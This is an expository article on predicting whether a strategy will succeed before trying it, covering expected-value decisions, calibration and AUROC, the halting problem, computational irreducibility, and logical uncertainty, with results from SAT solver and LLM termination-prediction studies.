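# Predicting whether a strategy will succeed before trying it

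## Success, cost and uncertainty before an attempt

An agent that has more than one way to solve a problem often has to pick one before it can tell which will work. Predicting whether a strategy will succeed draws on decision theory, which covers how to choose well under this uncertainty, and on the theory of computation, which covers what anyone can learn about a procedure without running it.

An agent has twenty minutes of computer time and two programs for solving a logic puzzle called a satisfiability (SAT) problem. The puzzle is a long formula whose variables can each be true or false. Solving it means finding values that make the whole formula true, or proving that none exist. If the agent gives all twenty minutes to the wrong program, it will have no answer when the time runs out.

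Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) ran seven real solvers under this limit in *SATzilla*. One of them, March_dl04, solved 85% of the randomly generated puzzles but only 42% of those from industrial applications. Another, Eureka, solved 40% of the random puzzles and 84% of the industrial ones. These percentages exclude puzzles that none of the seven solved, and the solvers date from about 2007, so the figures don't show how current ones perform. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) report in *Automated Algorithm Selection* that different algorithms do best on different cases of practically every hard search or optimisation problem, and that nobody generally knows beforehand which algorithm suits a given case. A bad pick can waste a lot of time, since run times on SAT puzzles of the same size can range from milliseconds to weeks.

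A *strategy* is a procedure that uses time or other resources and either reaches its goal or does not. Each solver, with its twenty-minute limit, is a strategy. An *attempt* is an actual run of all or part of a strategy, using all the time and other resources that run requires. An agent *commits* when it gives the task to one strategy and stops considering the others. An *in-advance estimate* is a probability of success that the agent states before the attempt begins.

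If a model solves a task while estimating its chance of success, the estimate no longer comes before the attempt. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models (programs that generate text and code) how likely they were to solve short coding tasks. They had to set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero for some models, because those models could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving an estimate.

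### Why the agent does not know the outcome

Some of the uncertainty can come from chance. *ML Supported Predictions for SAT Solvers Performance* (2021) describes a solver that runs on several processor threads. On the same puzzle, with the same settings, its running time varied between runs, and it sometimes found no solution, although every test puzzle was built to have exactly one. An agent could not learn how the next run will go by studying the puzzle more closely.

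The agent may also lack information about the problem. If it does not know whether its puzzle is random or industrial, it cannot tell whether 85% or 42% is the better guide to March_dl04, but asking whoever supplied the puzzle would settle this. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines it as uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that arises from the inherent randomness of an event. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that the boundary is partly a matter of choice, because a more detailed analysis can attribute to lack of knowledge what a simpler one attributes to chance. For example, the timing of processor threads has physical causes, but an agent that cannot track them can reasonably treat the timing as random.

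Now suppose that the agent has the full puzzle and the full text of the program, and that the program always runs the same way on the same input. The agent has nothing left to observe, and its information already determines whether the program will finish within twenty minutes, but it does not know the answer because it has not done the computation. This is *logical uncertainty*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from ordinary ignorance with an example in which someone knows exactly what program a computer runs but cannot predict its output. The program's input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, which the person has never calculated. The person could work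 out the digit by thought alone, but not the result of the coin toss.

Most real cases mix all of these, but logical uncertainty makes this subject distinctive. A rain forecaster has to wait for the weather, whereas an agent with a deterministic solver could remove its doubt at any time by running the solver. But that would use the computation the prediction was supposed to save. A useful prediction therefore has to take less computation than the attempt, so it must skip some of the work and will sometimes be wrong. Xu and colleagues note that nobody can determine precisely how long an arbitrary algorithm will take on an arbitrary puzzle without running it. If there is no time limit, no general method can even determine whether a program will ever finish, because the problem is undecidable.

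When a deterministic strategy will either succeed every time or fail every time on a puzzle, a probability of 0.85 describes the agent's uncertainty about which will happen. It can be tested only over many cases. If an agent gives 0.85 to each of a hundred puzzles that it cannot tell apart, the solver should finish about 85 of them. For deterministic strategies, "true probability" below means the success rate across puzzles the agent cannot tell apart.

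### When an attempt is worth its cost

Let *R* be the payoff from success, *c* the cost of the attempt, which the agent pays whether or not it succeeds, and *p* the probability of success. The average net gain is *pR* − *c*. If the alternative is to do nothing, and the agent cares only about the average, it should attempt when

*pR* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*R*.

Suppose a solved puzzle is worth $10 and a twenty-minute run costs $4, so a run is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.4. If we treat the SATzilla percentages as probabilities, March_dl04 has a net value of $4.50 on a random puzzle and $0.20 on an industrial one. Eureka has a net value of $0 on a random puzzle and $4.40 on an industrial one. An agent that thinks both types are equally likely should run March_dl04, which averages $2.35, compared with $2.20 for Eureka. If the agent could learn the type first, it would run March_dl04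 on random puzzles and Eureka on industrial ones, for an average of $4.45. Knowing the type is therefore worth $2.10, and the agent should pay no more than that to inspect the puzzle.

When rewards differ, the option more likely to succeed is not always the better choice. In *Choosing Complexity*, Gill and Qiao (2026) had 307 students choose between an easier and a harder letter-typing rule, which they then had to follow without error for twenty letters within a minute. In one pair, success paid $5 under the easier rule and $9 under the harder one, and failure paid $1 under either. In pilot sessions, where participants had no choice of task, 98.1% succeeded at the easier rule and 51.5% at the harder. At those rates, the easier rule pays $4.92 on average and the harder one $5.12. These averages are close, so the better choice depends on each person's own chances of success. Gill and Qiao estimate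 that about 75% of the choices had the higher expected payoff for the person who made them. In all the other cases, people chose the harder rule when the easier one had the higher expected payoff.

An agent can apply the rule correctly and still lose money if its estimate of *p* is wrong. Suppose a contract pays 1 on success and loses 1 on failure. This is equivalent to staking 1 for a return of 2, so *R* = 2 and *c* = 1, and the agent should accept when *p* is above 0.5. The expected gain is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. An agent that believes *p* = 0.7 expects to gain 0.4 per contract. If the true probability is 0.4, it loses 0.2 on average. Over a hundred such contracts, it expects to gain 40 but loses about 20.

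Barkan and colleagues offered language models contracts of this sort, with one dollar at stake on each coding task and an even chance that the task was within the model's ability. The models decided roughly as a rational agent would given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, which made their decisions worse. An error in *p* does harm only when it moves the estimate across the threshold for accepting. For example, an agent that believes 0.9 when the truth is 0.6 is still right to accept.

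### Calibration and discrimination

Estimates can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the attempts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should succeed. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the attempts that succeed than to those that fail. Below are three invented agents' estimates for the same ten attempts, half of which succeed.

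| Attempt | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | success | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | success | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | success | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | success | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 6 | failure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | failure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 8 | failure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | failure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | failure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
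| **AUROC** | | **0.5** | **1.0** | **0.8** |

Agent A estimates a 0.5 chance of success for every attempt, and half the attempts succeed. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, because they don't help tell one attempt from another. *On Individual Risk* (2014) makes the same point with a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every second day. Another forecaster, who has a crystal ball, always predicts 0 or 1 and is always right, passes the same test of overall calibration.

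Agent B, by contrast, discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated. It gave every success a higher probability than every failure, but it expected 8.5 successes and there were five. Agent C is calibrated and discriminates fairly well. Four of the five attempts that it put at 0.8 succeeded, as did one of the five that it put at 0.2.

The bottom row gives the usual measure of discrimination, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Each point on the curve treats estimates at or above some threshold as predictions of success, and plots the share of actual successes that meet the threshold against the share of actual failures that meet it. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agent C has 25 such pairs,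 with 16 in the right order, 8 tied and 1 in the wrong order, so its AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.8.

AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. As *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) explains, any rescaling that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged. This matters when the three agents are offered the earlier contract, which pays 1 for success and −1 for failure. Agent B accepts all ten contracts and earns nothing. But someone with a record of B's past estimates would soon notice that 0.9 goes with success and 0.8 with failure, and could use B's estimates to earn the maximum of 5. Agent C accepts five contracts and earns 3 without help. Agent A's estimates are exactly at the threshold. It would earn zero on these ten attempts whether it accepted every contract or none, and no correction to its estimates can improve on that.

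Poor calibration can often be corrected using a record of similar cases, but improving poor discrimination takes better information or more thought. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, though with estimates made after the attempt. A GPT model reviewed finished software fixes and estimated the chance that each was correct. Its estimates were much too high. A standard statistical rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but could not improve the AUROC, which was 0.58. The corrected estimates were about right on average but still did little to distinguish the fixes that worked from those that didn't.

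### Recognising success and undoing failure

The rule *pR* > *c* considers each attempt in isolation. When several strategies are available, the best choice also depends a good deal on what the agent will know and what it can still do after an attempt.

An agent can quickly check a proposed solution to a SAT puzzle by putting the values into the formula. It can therefore safely run several solvers in parallel and, as Kerschke and colleagues describe, stop them all as soon as one has solved the puzzle. Suppose that two strategies have independent chances of success of 0.6 and 0.5. At least one of them succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that can recognise a correct answer has a 0.8 chance of success. An agent that can't must choose between two candidate answers. Unless comparing them helps it choose, its best chance is still 0.6, and the second attempt was wasted.

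Success is harder to check in many tasks than it is in SAT. Someone looking for the shortest delivery route can see which of two routes is shorter but may not know whether a third is shorter still. Checks on software can mislead. In one case from Kaddour and colleagues, an agent that had only read the task and the existing code put the chance of a successful fix at 45%, naming a technical detail it thought the fix would probably get wrong. Another agent using the same underlying model then reviewed the finished fix, found the logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the fix failed. Failure can also be hard to recognise, because a solver that runs out of time might have found the answer a second later.

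Whether an agent should try a strategy depends partly on whether it can undo a failed attempt. Let *V* be the value of the agent's best fallback, and suppose that the first strategy's failure gives no information about the fallback's chances. If failure leaves the fallback intact, trying the first strategy yields *pR* − *c* + (1 − *p*)*V* on average, which is better than going straight to the fallback when *p*(*R* − *V*) > *c*. If failure destroys the fallback, the condition is *pR* − *c* > *V*, which is harder to meet. With *R* = 10, *c* = 1, *V* = 4 and *p* = 0.3, trying the first strategy yields an average of 4.8 if the agent can undo a failure and 2 if it cannot, compared with 4 for going straight to the fallback, so the agent should try the first strategy only if it can undo a failure.

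When a SAT solver fails, the puzzle is unchanged and the agent can try another solver. Barkan and colleagues used contracts that allowed a single submission, and they mention a harsher case, a cyberattack in which one failed step can lead to detection. Even a harmless failure takes time, however. An agent that has spent twelve of its twenty minutes on March_dl04 has only eight left for Eureka, whose chance of finishing in eight minutes may be well below its chance in twenty.

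## Why no general method can foresee the result of every computation

A perfect success predictor would take the text of any program and an input, and output "succeeds" or "fails". Suppose for now that a program succeeds if it eventually finishes and fails if it runs forever. The predictor may run for any finite time, but it must always give a correct answer. No such predictor can exist, even for programs that use no randomness. The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

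### A program that does the opposite

Suppose that someone has written a perfect predictor, *P*. Anyone could then use it to write another program, *D*, which works as follows:

1. *D* receives the text of some program, *X*.
2. *D* runs *P* to find out whether *X* would finish if it received its own text as input.
3. If *P* outputs "succeeds", *D* enters an endless loop. If *P* outputs "fails", *D* stops immediately.

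There is nothing improper about giving a program its own text. A program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

When *D* runs on its own text, *P* has to predict in step 2 whether that same run will finish. If *P* outputs "succeeds", *D* loops forever, so it fails. If *P* outputs "fails", *D* stops, so it succeeds. *P* is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is never wrong.

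The argument doesn't depend on how *P* works, so it applies to any predictor that is itself a program. Adding a rule to *P* that gives the right answer for *D* creates a new predictor, which will fail on a new opposite program built from it.

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will finish. It is undecidable, meaning no program answers it correctly in every case. *Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will* (2014) adapts the proof to an agent choosing between two options. An algorithm that could always predict the agent's choice in finite time would lead to the same contradiction as a program that solved the halting problem.

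The difficulty extends beyond predicting whether a program will finish. Under Rice's theorem of 1953, as stated in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026), every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on its code or running time. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

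No checker can always tell whether a program sorts every list correctly. Suppose one could. Take any program *M* and any input *x*, and write a new program that first runs *M* on *x*, ignores the result, and then sorts its list by a method known to work. The new program sorts correctly if *M* finishes on *x*, and never starts sorting if *M* does not. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for almost any job an agent might want a program to do.

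### Predictions with a time limit

Real strategies have deadlines. Whether a solver will succeed within twenty minutes depends on its running time, so Rice's theorem does not cover the question. It is decidable, because we can run the solver for twenty minutes and check whether it succeeded. But a prediction is only useful if it takes less work than running the solver for that long.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that no general method can always manage this. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies their proof to what he calls deciders. A decider is a program that takes the description of a problem and outputs yes or no. It has a limit of *T* steps, which grows with the combined length of its own text and the problem's description, and if it has given no answer by then, its answer counts as no. Number all the deciders and all the problems, and imagine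 an infinite table of their answers. Its top corner might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Diagonal reversed | no | yes | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, so it differs from decider 1's answer on problem 1, decider 2's answer on problem 2, and so on. Since the table has a row for every decider with this time limit, no program can produce the last row within the limit.

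Suppose a predictor could work out any entry in fewer than about *T* steps. A program could then use the predictor to find the diagonal entry for each problem, reverse that entry, and so produce the last row within the limit. That is impossible, so the predictor must sometimes need about *T* steps or more.

Later work tightened the bound. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives the modern version, the time hierarchy theorem, for Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. For inputs of length *n*, increasing the allowed time by a factor that grows faster than log *n* makes new problems solvable. For example, some problems can be solved in roughly *n*²(log *n*)² steps but not in roughly *n*² steps. One machine can simulate another step by step with only a logarithmic slowdown, so a general predictor that simply runs the program is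 already close to the best possible.

The theorem's bound is in steps rather than seconds, so a fast computer can finish simulating a program before a slow computer finishes running it. The bound also applies to the worst cases for a predictor that has to handle every program, so it sets no minimum number of steps for predicting how one particular solver will do on one particular puzzle.

### Predicting one's own decision

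An agent deciding which solver to run is also carrying out a computation. Lloyd argues that the agent can't in general predict its decision sooner than it can make it.

He considers a decider with a second input, which can hold the description of any decider, including itself. The decider can then either make a decision directly or work out what the described decider would choose. When it has to predict its own decisions, the reversed-diagonal argument applies again, so some predictions must take longer than the decisions themselves. Informally, if an agent could always tell at step 100 what it would decide at step 1,000, it could use the remaining steps to decide the opposite.

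The proof covers only some decisions. Lloyd writes that anyone predicting a decision must "on average" do at least as much computing as the person who makes it, but he doesn't prove anything about averages. His own habits are a counterexample to the idea that decisions are usually hard to foresee. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

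Lloyd uses the result to explain why people feel free even if their brains are deterministic. He thinks they feel free because they can't know what they will decide until they have gone through the process of deciding. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, agree that this may explain why agents *appear* free, but argue that it does little to show whether they *are* free.

Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John, who chooses his breakfast from thousands of dishes. The night before, someone makes a perfect scan of John and his apartment, and a computer locked in a safe simulates them. The simulation gets the breakfast right, but it might finish before or after John chooses. Krumm and Müller argue that any implications for John's freedom are the same in both cases, so computing speed can't determine whether he is free. They think it matters more whether every successful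 simulation has to reproduce the thoughts and feelings that led John to his choice. They conjecture that something similar is true of a large class of programs, but they have not found a fully satisfactory way to formalize this conjecture, and they have not proved it.

An agent choosing between strategies needs predictions quickly, because even a correct prediction can't help if it arrives after the agent has to choose.

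### Shortcuts and fastest methods

Some computations have large shortcuts. Zwirn and Delahaye discuss elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules.

Under rule 158, starting from one black cell (written 1, with white as 0), the second row after the start is 11101 and the fourth is 111011101. Every second row adds another 1110, so the thousandth is 1110 repeated 500 times, followed by a final 1. Anyone who knows this can write the row down directly, without the roughly one million cell updates needed to work through all the earlier rows.

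Nobody has found a comparable formula for rule 30, which starts from the same single cell and produces a pattern that looks random. Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its state after *n* steps is to go through the steps. He conjectures that most processes that aren't obviously simple are irreducible. If he is right, predicting exactly how most of them turn out takes roughly as much work as running them.

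Irreducibility has proved difficult to define precisely. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any single finite result just prints it. For example, some program contains the thousandth row of rule 30 and prints it without any calculation. Likewise, if the question is whether a particular solver will solve a particular puzzle in twenty minutes, either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives the right answer immediately, but the agent doesn't know which.

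A useful definition therefore has to consider programs that give the right state for *every* *n*. Requiring these programs to pass through exactly the same states as the original process would be too strict, because a program could pass through slightly altered copies and convert the last one at the end. Zwirn and Delahaye allow for such copies by defining a process as irreducible, roughly, if every efficient program for finding its *n*th state must pass through data from which the earlier states are quick to recover. Krumm and Müller comment that it isn't clear how many processes meet this definition.

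Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, want to apply irreducibility to a single run from a fixed starting point, where ordinary measures of complexity don't work. They suggest that a run can count as irreducible when nobody knows a shortcut. This fits the printing problem better, since the program that prints the answer may exist without anyone being able to identify it. But it also means that a run could stop being irreducible when someone discovers a shortcut.

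Predicting whether a computation will succeed may be easier than predicting its whole result. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) describes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata that seem to have no shortcut for predicting their full detail. Treating groups of cells as single cells makes it possible to predict large-scale features of some of these automata, though apparently not of Rule 30. An agent choosing a solver only needs to know whether the run will succeed, and a shortcut for predicting that may exist even when there is none for predicting the details.

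There may also be no fastest strategy for an agent to find. Manuel Blum's speedup theorem shows that for some problems, every program that solves the problem is much slower than some other program that also solves it. For some problems, whenever a program takes 2^*m* steps on a sufficiently large input, another program takes no more than *m*. A third program improves on the second by the same standard, and so on without end. Zenil and colleagues note that the theorem is also highly non-constructive, so it doesn't provide the faster program.

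This probably has little effect on ordinary choices. Zwirn says that the problems were constructed to prove the theorem, and that most experts think no natural problem behaves this way. Leonid Levin proved that for a wide class of problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, there is a program that no other can beat by more than a constant factor. That constant can be very large, so the best program in theory may be a poor choice for a twenty-minute run.

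### When success depends on another reasoner

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The predictor *P* and the program *D* were in effect playing this game, and *D* always won because it could run *P* before making its move.

Suppose instead that both players are deterministic programs, each has the other's code, and both predict correctly. The first program would then show the same side as the second, while the second showed the opposite side from the first. This is impossible, so they can't both predict correctly. If each program predicts by simulating the other, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program will decide before time runs out.

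A program allowed to run for many more steps than a simple opponent could simulate that opponent and win every round. The opponent's best defence is to choose heads or tails at random, with equal chances, which wins half the rounds on average however much computing the other player does. Each player's correct advance estimate of their chance of winning a round is then 0.5, and more computing cannot improve it.

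John Nachbar proved in 1997 that when players meet repeatedly, predicting well can conflict with responding well. Suppose each player can learn to predict any opponent whose strategy belongs to some broad set. The set is similar for both players, and for every strategy it contains, it also contains simple variations, such as the strategy in matching pennies that always shows the opposite side of the coin. In matching pennies and many other repeated games, if both players respond optimally to their predictions, at least one will use a strategy outside the set, which its opponent may be unable to predict. Enlarging the set doesn't help as long as it keeps these features, because at least one player's best response will still be outside it.

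Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a stronger conclusion in 2001 about players who don't know each other's payoffs. They took a game like matching pennies and changed the payoffs by small random amounts, so that each player knew only its own. They showed that perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning method they use. When a rational player acts on its prediction, the opponent sees the action and may change its own behaviour, which makes the prediction out of date. The players' predicted probabilities are far from the true ones in a fraction of rounds that never shrinks to zero.

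These results are about players who respond optimally. An opponent who shows heads too often out of habit is easy to predict and beat. But if a strategy's success depends on surprising a capable opponent, its past successes may be a poor guide to future ones, because the opponent can study them too.

### What the theorems leave open

The halting theorem rules out a predictor that handles all programs, always answers and is never wrong. A predictor that lacks any one of these properties can still be very useful.

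One option is to consider only certain kinds of program. Take a loop that works as follows: as long as *x* is above 0, subtract *y* from *x*, then add 1 to *y*. If *x* starts at 5 and *y* at −2, then *x* goes to 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and finally −2, where the loop stops. It is possible to see that the loop will stop from any starting point without running it. Each pass raises *y*, so *y* eventually becomes positive. From then on each pass lowers *x*, which can't go on falling forever and stay above 0. (This ignores the limit on the size of numbers that a real computer can store.)

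This kind of argument uses what computer scientists call a *ranking function*, which assigns each state of the program a value that falls with every pass and can't fall indefinitely. No single value of the form *ax* + *by* + *c*, with *a*, *b* and *c* fixed, works for this loop, but it is enough to use −*y* until *y* is positive and *x* from then on. Li, Hu and colleagues note in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) that every deterministic program that always finishes has a ranking function. The halting theorem means that no general method can always find one.

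The tool RAINFALL looks for ranking functions in single-loop C programs. A language model proposes a function, and a separate program checks whether it proves that the loop stops. If the check fails, the tool sends the model a description of the fault and prompts it to try again. The tool outputs either a proof or "unknown". On 358 programs that all finish, it found proofs for 333, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, the winner of the termination category in the 2026 software verification competition (SV-COMP). Since a proof has to pass the check, nearly all of the tool's mistakes should be "unknown" results for programs that do finish.

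Suppose that *P* may also output "unknown", and that *D* stops when *P* does so. If *P* is never wrong and always outputs something, it has to output "unknown" when *D* runs on its own text, because either of the other answers would be false. *D* then stops. Anyone who knows these two facts about *P* can work out that *D* will succeed, but *P* can't output that answer without making it false.

Another option is to accept some errors and state probabilities. *D* can still make *P* inaccurate, for example by failing whenever *P* gives it a probability of success above 0.5 and succeeding otherwise, so that *P* is always off by at least 0.5. But nobody designs industrial SAT puzzles to contradict a particular predictor, and *P* could be well calibrated on those and discriminate well between them. Lloyd mentions a result that any algorithm for predicting decisions must sometimes fail, although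 better algorithms can have lower failure rates. Logical induction, the method of Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to results that nobody has yet computed. The no-free-lunch theorems set a separate limit, on the performance of methods averaged over all possible problems.

Zenil and colleagues tested a fallible predictor of this kind. They ran every Turing machine of two small sizes, about three million machines, on 21 inputs each, and stopped any run that hadn't finished after 1,000 steps. They then used a program that looks for patterns in number sequences to fill in the missing outputs. In one example, a machine output 3, 6, 9 and 12 for its first four inputs, didn't finish on the fifth, and output 18 and 21 for the next two. The program filled in 15. Such a guess can be wrong because the machine might never finish on that input, so they ran some machines for longer to check.

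### Predicting termination in practice

Sultan and colleagues tested how well language models predict whether programs will finish, using 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP. Of these, 65.6% finish on every possible input, and the rest run forever on at least one. A prediction can do more than save time in this case, because running a program can't prove that it never stops, and there may be too many inputs to try.

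They kept the competition's scoring rule:

| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says that the program always finishes | +2 |
| Correctly says that it can run forever, with a valid proof | +1 |
| Correctly says that it can run forever, without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrongly says that it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly says that it always finishes | −32 |

These penalties discourage guessing. If a model assigns probability *p* to a program always finishing, that verdict earns 2*p* − 32(1 − *p*) points on average, which is better than answering "unknown" only if *p* is above 0.94. The same threshold applies to the verdict that a program can run forever, if the model has a valid proof. Without a proof, that verdict cannot earn points.

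Sultan and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first used a single answer for each program. The second took ten answers, ignored any that were "unknown", and gave a verdict only if the rest all agreed. They also calculated F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. For programs that can run forever, the F1 score combines the share of the model's run-forever verdicts that were correct with the share of such programs that it identified. The F1 scores and proof rates below are for single answers, and the last three rows show specialised verification tools from the competition.

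| Model or tool | Points, one answer | Points, ten answers | F1, always finishes | F1, can run forever | Correct run-forever verdicts with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27.3% |
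| PROTON | 3,685 | – | – | – | – |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – | – | – | – |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – | – | – | – |

The maximum possible score was 4,079. With ten answers per program, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat two of the three tools and came close to the third, PROTON, which won the competition. The comparison isn't exact, because the models didn't run under competition conditions and their costs weren't comparable with those of the tools. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show what current ones can do. CWM did worse than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though its developers at Meta trained it partly on step-by-step records of more than 120 million Python functions as they ran, according to *CWM* (2025).

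The weaker models gained most from being able to withhold a verdict. Requiring agreement raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895, although it left 23% of programs without a verdict. The same change lowered its F1 score for programs that can run forever from 0.78 to 0.59, because F1 counts "unknown" as a mistake. Whether the more cautious version is better therefore depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

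Undecidability evidently doesn't prevent accurate predictions on a collection like this. Most of the programs are fairly short, and as Sultan and colleagues note, nobody designed the collection to defeat predictors. All the models scored lower on longer programs. GPT-5 made hardly any errors on simple loops and recursion but failed on 15% of one group of programs that run several threads at once.

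The models were much worse at proving their verdicts. To prove that a program can run forever, a model had to produce a graph of a loop that the program could stay in indefinitely, which UAutomizer checked. GPT-5's graphs were always in the right format, but fewer than half of those that accompanied a correct verdict passed the check. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since the competition accepts a proof if any of several checkers confirms it, and Sultan and colleagues used only one. Program length may also affect the rate. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid graph 80% of the time. When it only had to state which inputs would make the program run forever, it was right 87% of the time.

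GPT-5's proof rates imply that about 97% of its single-answer run-forever verdicts were correct. Because it gave valid proofs for only 41.4% of the correct ones, it needed about 97.5% accuracy to break even. With a valid proof for every correct verdict, it would have needed only 94%. If every program counts equally, those verdicts lost GPT-5 about a tenth of a point each on average, and it would have done slightly better to answer "unknown" whenever it thought a program could run forever.

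## Probabilities for results that logic already fixes

An agent that has a deterministic solver's code and the whole puzzle might still put the chance of success at 0.85. Under standard probability theory this is a mistake, because anything that follows logically from what the agent knows has probability 1, and anything that contradicts it has probability 0. The code and the puzzle together determine whether the solver succeeds, so the agent's estimate must be 1 or 0.

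Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If statement A implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In standard logic, every statement implies every truth of arithmetic, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. Anyone following the rules of probability must then be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument makes the denial certain, so the claim gets probability 0. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit and assigns 0.1, because there are ten possible digits, therefore breaks the rules whether or not the digit is a 7.

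Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. The usual argument for it concerns betting. Suppose the agent will buy or sell, at 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. Anyone who has calculated the digit is sure to profit, gaining 90 cents by buying the ticket if the digit is a 7 or 10 cents by selling it if not. The agent can protect itself only by calculating the digit too. Leonard Savage, who had helped establish the theory, objected in 1967 that the calculation would be wasteful if it cost more than the bet was worth.

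### Early proposals

The British statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. He later used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change through thought alone. His main example, in *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), was chess. The position on the board already determines the result of perfect play, but a player's estimate of the chances changes as they work through the possible moves.

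A small SAT puzzle shows how such a probability might change. With three variables, there are eight combinations of values to check. Suppose an agent thinks the puzzle is as likely to have no solution as to have exactly one, which is equally likely to be any of the eight. After *k* combinations have failed, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 8/(16 − *k*) that there is no solution. This is 0.5 at the start, 0.67 after four failures, 0.89 after seven and 1 after eight, even though the puzzle stays the same. The agent has to assume the starting probability of 0.5, because Bayes' rule doesn't supply it.

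In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking redefined possibility so that something is possible for a person if they don't know it to be false, even if it contradicts other things they know. A person then has to give a logical truth probability 1 only once they know it is a logical truth. This also weakens the betting argument, because an agent that loses to someone who has calculated the digit was merely less well informed. The agent is at fault only if it could have recognised the losing bets from what it knew.

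Relaxing the rules until the agent finds a proof permits an estimate of 0.1 for the digit, but it also permits 0.97. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this approach doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before then.

Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) requires an agent's probabilities to be consistent only across the statements it is considering, given the deductions it is able to make. For the digit of pi, the agent might consider only the ten statements "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on. It knows that exactly one is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and if it has no reason to favour any of them, each gets 0.1. The statements "the solver will finish" and "the solver will not finish" have no such symmetry. An agent has to learn from other computations to arrive at a probability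 of 0.85.

### Prices for sentences

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to results that logic already fixes. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that revises its probabilities once a day while a slow, mechanical process proves theorems. By day *n*, for example, the process might have found every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner has to give good probabilities to sentences long before the process reaches them.

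Each sentence is like a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that if the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50% on a given day, anyone may buy the share from the reasoner, or sell it to the reasoner, for 50 cents that day.

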